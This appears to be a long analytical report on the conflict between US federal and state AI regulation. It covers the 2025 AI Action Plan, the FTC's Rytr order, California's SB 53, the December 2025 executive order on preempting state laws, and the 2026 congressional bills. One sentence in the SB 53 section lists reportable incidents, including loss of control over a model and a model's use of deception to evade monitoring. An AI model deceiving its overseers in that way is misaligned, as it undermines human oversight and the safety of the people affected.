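The FTC enforces federal consumer protection law. The plan calls for a review of the investigations the agency began under President Joe Biden, and of all its final orders, to find any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Andrews reported this as a request to the FTC, but Zweifel-Keegan noted that the plan does not specify who would carry out the review. He still thought the FTC was the most likely candidate.

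Immediately after describing this FTC review, Andrews wrote that "both provisions are aimed at limiting states' willingness to regulate AI". Andrews may have meant the OMB and FCC recommendations, which appear together in the paragraph before the one on the FTC, and the statement is fair for those two. But because it follows the FTC paragraph, many readers will have taken it to cover the FTC review too. It is wrong about that review, which concerns federal enforcement. If the FTC cancels one of its orders, every state law stays in force, and a state attorney general can still sue the same company under state law.

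The FTC is known to have cancelled only one order under the plan, against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool that could draft customer reviews, among other things. The FTC accused the company in 2024 of enabling its users to deceive people, and Rytr settled by agreeing not to offer any service for generating reviews. Zweifel-Keegan suggested in July 2025 that the case was a good candidate for re-examination because both Republican commissioners had dissented from it.

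The FTC set the order aside that December in a 2-0 vote. In the *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners cited the Action Plan and found that the original complaint had not alleged that anyone created and used a false review with the tool. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order Pursuant to White House AI Action* called the decision the first FTC action to implement the plan. No state lost money or had a law overturned as a result.

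The FTC review could affect states indirectly, because many state consumer protection laws resemble the federal one and courts often look to the FTC's interpretation. But a less active FTC may give states more reason to regulate. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports argued that companies should be legally responsible when their design choices make harm more likely, and his organisation told Andrews that the review could give developers "free rein" to release harmful products such as voice-cloning tools. State legislators who share that fear are likely to want more state law. The FTC did address state AI laws in a July 2026 proposal, but that proposal followed the December order.

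### Testing, standards and the reactions

Most of the plan does not concern the states. Andrews reported on its proposals for evaluations (tests of how reliably AI systems perform) and for adding AI to the government's procedures for responding to cyber incidents. The plan also recommends regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI tools with regulators' support. Andrews wrote that participants would share data with the government before their products go to market. Under the plan's text, they would instead commit to "open sharing of data and results", and this commitment is not limited to the period before release.

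The most practical change for AI governance professionals concerned the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The plan recommends removing the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The IAPP's analysis of 755 comments from organisations on the forthcoming plan found that a significant number considered the framework a workable standard and wanted to keep or extend it. Few asked for action against "woke AI". Without the references, companies could still check for discrimination, but compliance staff would find it harder to justify the work by pointing to federal guidance.

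Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Andrews there was no reason to weaken the framework in this way. He welcomed the plan's support for open models, evaluations and security but thought the pressure on states and the attempt to regulate AI's truthfulness outweighed them. The US Chamber of Commerce praised the plan for fixing a landscape "hobbled by conflicting state-level laws". This overstated the plan's effect, since it repealed none of those laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, focused on helping more organisations adopt AI, which its chief executive, Victoria Espinel, considered the key to competitiveness.

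### Stockburger on uncertainty

Peter Stockburger, who leads the US AI advisory team at the law firm Dentons, told the IAPP that lighter federal regulation does not necessarily lead organisations to adopt AI faster, and that the plan's approach to state regulation adds uncertainty.

He may have had in mind a case like a hospital group that uses AI to prioritise patients in several states. If Congress had passed the moratorium, the group's lawyers could have told it which laws it no longer had to prepare for, apart from some disputes about wording. The plan left all those laws in force, so the hospitals still had to comply with them while guessing whether a legislature would weaken its law to protect federal grants, or whether the FCC would find a way to preempt it. Some hospitals might reasonably put off buying the software until they knew.

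Stockburger expected organisations with mature governance frameworks to face more complex compliance but also to gain from the plan, citing open-source models, better access to datasets, infrastructure, and federal guidance on evaluation and transparency. Such organisations already keep a list of their AI systems and records of how they tested them, so when a state changes its law they may only have to revise a notice or an assessment. A company starting from nothing has to build all of this while the rules change. If Stockburger is right, the plan may have helped large, well-prepared companies more than the small ones that supporters of federal preemption usually say they want to protect.

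He gave no estimate of how many companies would delay, and compliance lawyers do benefit when compliance is complicated. But he also said that much of the plan's impact would depend on how agencies carried it out and how the balance between federal and state power developed. That forecast was better than the Chamber's, since agencies did little with the recommendations on states in the following months.

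Ashley Casovan, who runs the IAPP AI Governance Center, read the plan more favourably in an IAPP column. Casovan also thought AI adoption was the main difficulty, citing Federal Reserve figures that put US adoption at 20% to 40%, but attributed the difficulty to a lack of trust and AI literacy. Casovan therefore valued the plan's proposals on training, standards and sandboxes. Stockburger was more concerned about conflict between the federal government and the states.

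The plan's diagnosis supports both of them. It attributes slow adoption partly to distrust and a lack of clear governance standards, and partly to "a complex regulatory landscape". The recommendations on training and standards address the first problem, while those on states were meant to address the second but probably made it worse in the short run by adding federal threats on top of state laws that companies still had to obey.

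Casovan wrote that the plan would limit funding "if states seek to regulate AI", which slightly overstates it, because the plan exempts prudent laws. The IAPP counted four comprehensive state AI bills that had passed and ten that were still active. Casovan wondered whether some states would forgo federal money or whether the plan would have a chilling effect.

### California's SB 53

California went ahead with its own law two months after the plan came out, when Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. In the IAPP's report on the signing, Andrews explained that the main duties fall on frontier-model developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework describing how it makes its models safe and which standards it uses. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries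 of their assessments of catastrophic risk.

The same office collects reports of critical safety incidents, including from the public. Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that could cause death or injury, and a model's use of deception to evade monitoring. Employees who raise concerns get legal protection. Incident reports and risk assessments are exempt from public records laws, so outsiders may never learn what went wrong, even though they can read a company's promises.

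The law is milder than SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Lily Li, founder of the law firm Metaverse Law, told Andrews that the earlier bill would have let the attorney general seek penalties for harms resulting from AI and would have required outside audits. SB 53 caps the penalty for a violation at $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that has to publish a framework.

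Li expected the law to have more effect through other routes. Consumers might use a company's disclosures as evidence in lawsuits over unfair or deceptive practices. If a developer promised in its framework to test for a certain danger before every release and then skipped the tests, a customer who suffered harm could argue that the promise was deceptive, but would still have to prove the harm and meet the other requirements of consumer law. The risk of lawsuits also gives companies a reason to promise as little as they can. Li thought the whistleblower rules could change companies from inside, because employees would have an explicit right to complain to regulators and keep their jobs. That route seems more dependable, since employees are far more likely than customers to know that a test was skipped.

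Shannon Yavorsky, a partner at the law firm Orrick, saw two models for other states: they could follow Colorado and regulate AI according to the risk of each use, or pass safety laws like California's SB 53. Colorado has since dropped much of its own model, while New York rewrote its RAISE Act to resemble SB 53. But Tyler Bridegan, an official in the Texas attorney general's office, expected the short term to bring many separate laws on specific uses of AI instead. Andrews reported in *Why targeted AI action could be the path for US regulation* that Bridegan and a colleague from Massachusetts pointed to child safety, consumer rights and AI-generated media.

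SB 53 also shows that the plan's distinction between prudent and burdensome laws leaves much open to interpretation. Anthropic supported the bill because it required practices the company said it already followed, and OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose it. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, called the same provisions "sweeping restrictions" that would chill entrepreneurship. A federal official could have cited either side when deciding whether California deserved a grant.

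In Connecticut, by contrast, State Senator James Maroney had repeatedly failed to pass a broad AI bill, and the governor's worries about the technology industry were an obstacle. After the plan's release, Maroney told Andrews that he would not change what he fought for, but "may have to change the way I talk about" it. He now hoped for general transparency requirements.

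## The December 2025 executive order and the return to Congress

A search found no report by Andrews on the December order or the bills that followed it. Duball covered the leaked draft for the IAPP. Zweifel-Keegan's column *Can the FTC preempt state AI laws?* credits Duball with the report on the signed order as well.

### From the SANDBOX Act to the defence bill

Cruz returned to AI on 10 September 2025, ten weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. His SANDBOX Act would let companies apply for two-year waivers, for up to ten years in total, from federal rules that hold back AI products. In return, they would agree to limit the risks. White reported for the IAPP in *US senator aims to advance US AI leadership with sandbox* that the bill does not explicitly mention preemption. But Kratsios used the hearing to repeat Obernolte's argument that differing state rules favour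 large companies.

By November, Republicans were considering adding a moratorium to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. This time Trump backed preemption openly, writing on 18 November that "we MUST have one Federal Standard". A draft executive order leaked the next day. Duball found little sign that opponents had changed their minds. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, said states had to lead because the federal government had not produced legislation. Republican governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas also objected.

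Congress left the moratorium out of the defence bill. DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) says the draft order was apparently paused during the attempt to include it, and McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026) attributes the signed order to that attempt's failure. If both accounts are right, the administration preferred legislation to an executive order.

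### What the order directs

The order, as the Federal Register (2025) printed it, declares a policy of "a minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". It then hands out tasks:

- The attorney general must set up an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days. Its "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the policy, on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt them, or that they are unlawful for some other reason.
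- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days. The list must include laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution.
- Commerce must also make states with laws on the list ineligible for BEAD "non-deployment" funds, the broadband money not needed for building networks, as far as federal law allows.
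- All agencies must assess whether they can reserve discretionary grants for states that have no conflicting AI law, or that sign an agreement not to enforce one while the grant runs.
- The FCC must consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- The FTC must explain in a policy statement when its ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to truthful outputs.
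- Two White House advisers must draft a federal framework for Congress that preempts conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, AI computing and data centre infrastructure, and state governments' own use of AI.

The order's exceptions, including the one for child safety laws, apply only to the proposal for Congress. ZwillGen therefore went too far in telling clients that the order explicitly exempts child safety laws from federal preemption efforts. Bullock (2025) noted in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that the task force could still sue over a child safety law and that agencies could still withhold grants because of one. Some conservative commentators thought agencies would never withhold grants for that reason.

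The leaked draft did not mention child safety. It also attacked California's SB 53 by name and dismissed the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risks. The signed order drops both passages and criticises only Colorado's law. Bullock therefore lowered his estimate that the administration would target SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable". The signed order also adds a requirement that agencies consult Sacks about grant conditions. This might make them more willing to withhold money, although Bullock doubted that one busy adviser could review every agency's grants.

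### The administration's case

The order says that fifty different state regimes make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. It also objects that some state laws require companies to build ideological bias into their models, and says Colorado's "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. Its third objection is that some laws regulate conduct outside the state's borders. The order argues that the United States is racing its adversaries for supremacy in AI and must act against the most onerous state laws until Congress sets a national standard.

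The first complaint is the most persuasive, but lawsuits are a poor remedy for it. If the Justice Department defeated Colorado's law, a start-up would have one fewer law to follow but still no national rule, which only Congress can provide. Bullock regards talk of a "federal framework" as mostly a euphemism for getting rid of state laws. The White House did send Congress a framework on 20 March 2026, though the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", according to Broadband Breakfast.

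### Would the legal theories work?

Duball asked two practitioners about the draft, and the passages they criticised remain in the signed order. Alexei Klestoff, a lawyer at ZwillGen, said the draft's claim that state laws require "false results" and "deceptive conduct" came with little or no explanation of how they do so. Danielle Davis of the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies, a think tank, called a unit devoted to challenging state AI protections "extraordinary". She said the Justice Department normally enforces a standard that Congress has set, but here "it would be using litigation to create one".

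Klestoff's objection matters most for the FTC's part of the order. Suppose a developer sells Colorado employers a tool that ranks job applicants. Tests show that it marks down older applicants, so the developer changes the scoring to comply with the state's 2024 AI Act. Under the order's theory, the new scores are untruthful, the state has made the developer deceive its customers, and the federal ban on deception overrides the state law.

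The developer's new scores may be truthful. A score is a prediction, and if the tool was trained on decisions by employers who avoided older applicants, the change could make it more accurate. Bullock adds that the Colorado Act covered only "unlawful" discrimination, so it would have required a false result only if some other valid law already did.

The FTC would have to show that even a false score was likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that affects the customer's decision before it could call the score deceptive. If the developer tells employers clearly how it adjusted the scores, they are not misled. Zweifel-Keegan and Bullock both make this point, which undermines the claim that the two laws conflict, because the developer can obey both.

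The FTC's power to preempt is also limited. Zweifel-Keegan explains that Congress designed the FTC Act to leave room for state consumer protection laws. The agency can override some of them by making a formal rule. In the 1980s it banned certain aggressive debt collection tactics that some states allowed, and a federal appeals court upheld the rule because it displaced state law only where the two directly conflicted. But such a rule takes about seven years to make, and the order asks only for a policy statement, which is not binding. The more realistic danger for companies is that the FTC could sue them for deceptive outputs even if a state law required them.

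The FCC's authority over AI is no stronger under the executive order than it was under the Action Plan. Bullock quotes Lawrence Spiwak, who firmly supports preemption but called stretching the Communications Act to cover state AI laws "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

The administration's position is stronger on broadband money. The ruling against the Transportation Department's immigration conditions rested partly on the Administrative Procedure Act, but the BEAD statute exempts broadband decisions from that act. The statute also requires courts to uphold those decisions unless they result from corruption, fraud or misconduct. States could argue that these protections do not apply when an agency exceeds its authority, but Bullock describes that exception as narrow.

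The states have the better argument on the merits. The order asserts that differing AI laws threaten broadband projects, which Bullock finds hard to take seriously. A law that requires an AI company to publish its safety tests hardly affects an internet provider laying cable in rural Montana.

### What the order had produced by December 2026

The Justice Department set up the task force on time, in a memo of 9 January 2026 that it pointed out to S&P Global Market Intelligence. (In November the department announced another AI task force, which coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, as Dille (2026) reported in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.)

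The Justice Department made its first known move against a state AI law on 24 April, when it intervened in xAI's lawsuit over the Colorado AI Act. According to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), the department argued that the Act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It objected that the Act required companies to prevent unintentional unequal effects by race or sex but excused some discrimination meant to promote diversity. The department did not rely on either of the grounds that the order spells out.

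This argument avoids Davis's objection, since the department can enforce the Constitution without a federal AI standard. Colorado could have answered the first part by pointing to the word "unlawful" in its definition of discrimination, but it would have needed a separate defence for the diversity exemption. No court decided either question, because Colorado replaced the Act in May. The argument would also do little against safety laws such as SB 53, which do not deal with discrimination.

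In August the department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported that the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its view in a lawsuit between other parties. The White House had said it would not target state laws that protect consumers and children, and Minnesota could fairly describe its ban as such a law.

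That assurance appears in ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story of 14 June. The story also found no sign that the White House had carried out its threat to sue over a state AI law or withhold money. It omitted the Colorado case, although the department had joined a company's lawsuit there rather than filing its own. By 29 November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force would get a court ruling before Congress passed a law.

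The Commerce Department's list was due on 11 March 2026, but the department does not appear to have published it. The broadband penalty applies only to states with laws on the list, so it cannot yet be imposed on any state. The FCC's 90-day deadline for opening a proceeding starts only when Commerce publishes the list, which may explain why the FCC has not acted. Other agencies can set grant conditions without the list, but the order gives them no deadline.

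The FTC's statement was due on the same day. On 1 July the commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed version, which had still not been made final in late November. The FTC said that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". This is true of almost any state law, and the difficult part is showing that a conflict exists.

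The proposal would also have the FTC pursue companies that distort their systems' outputs towards undisclosed aims, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026). The word "undisclosed" suggests that a company could avoid FTC action by telling its customers about those aims. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, urged the agency to withdraw the proposal, arguing that the FTC cannot preempt state laws that Congress has left in place and that judging which AI outputs are accurate enough would violate the First Amendment.

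### What lawyers told companies to do

Law firms told companies to keep complying with state laws and suggested what to watch. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* called the Commerce Department's list an important early sign of how far the administration's policy would reach. Alston & Bird thought state rules on AI outputs, disclosures and alleged bias might face more scrutiny.

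Zweifel-Keegan suggested that companies facing conflicting demands from the FTC and a state rule on AI outputs explain to users what shapes those outputs. Doing so takes little effort and is good practice whether the state or the federal government prevails.

He also thought the order could partly achieve its aim just by existing, because lobbyists, legislators, product teams and executives could cite it as a sign that the legal risk around AI was fading. Any company that believed this was taking a risk, because the December order targets state AI laws and offers little help against lawsuits under general consumer law. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. They relied on laws against unfair and deceptive practices, as Zweifel-Keegan reported in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading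 beyond social media*.

Gibson Dunn had told companies to assume that states would keep passing and enforcing AI laws, and the states did. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. Many were narrower than earlier bills and covered topics such as how chatbots interact with children. In its survey of the year, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, also found bipartisan interest (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*).

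These counts do not rule out a chilling effect, because they would not include a bill that a legislator in a state that depends on broadband money decided not to introduce.

### The 2026 bills and the midterms

In June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it also placed federal duties on the most powerful AI developers. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the duties were too weak. The Associated Press described "withering criticism" from leading members of both parties.

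On 23 July the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to BillTrack50's summary, licensed outside organisations would assess whether the largest developers' safety frameworks adequately reduce catastrophic risks, and the commerce secretary could suspend the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

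In exchange, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still regulate the companies and people who use AI, protect minors, set rules for their own purchases and enforce general laws.

Colorado's new rules on automated decisions would probably mostly survive because they apply to companies that use such tools. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are at greater risk because they deal mainly with transparency and incident reports, although the word "new" leaves room to argue that existing laws are safe. Illinois has gone further than either by requiring independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, as Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The bill would put that requirement at risk too.

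On 19 November 2026, Trahan published an explanation of the bill that called for "floor preemption", under which a state law survives if it protects people more than the federal law does. For example, New York generally allows 72 hours to report a safety incident, and California allows 15 days. If Congress set a limit of seven days, New York's rule would stand and California's would be preempted.

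That comparison is easy because both rules set a number of days. Judges would find it much harder to decide whether an Illinois audit protects people more than a federal assessment with different standards. A floor would also do less for companies that want a single rule, since they would still have to meet the strictest state's requirements. But it would remove the objection that Congress was taking away existing protections.

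The FRONTIER Act has three sponsors from each party, but LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no action since the House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In September, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general also urged Congress to immediately set up a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026).

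Democrats won control of both chambers in the November midterms and will decide which bills reach a vote from January 2027. In 2025, Duball described them as a "firm no" on preemption, especially outside a negotiated bipartisan law. Another moratorium with no federal rules attached therefore has very little chance. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election but think a federal standard is possible. Trump would have to sign it, or Congress would need two-thirds majorities to override a veto. A standard that set only a minimum would protect some of the strict state laws that the December order set out to remove.
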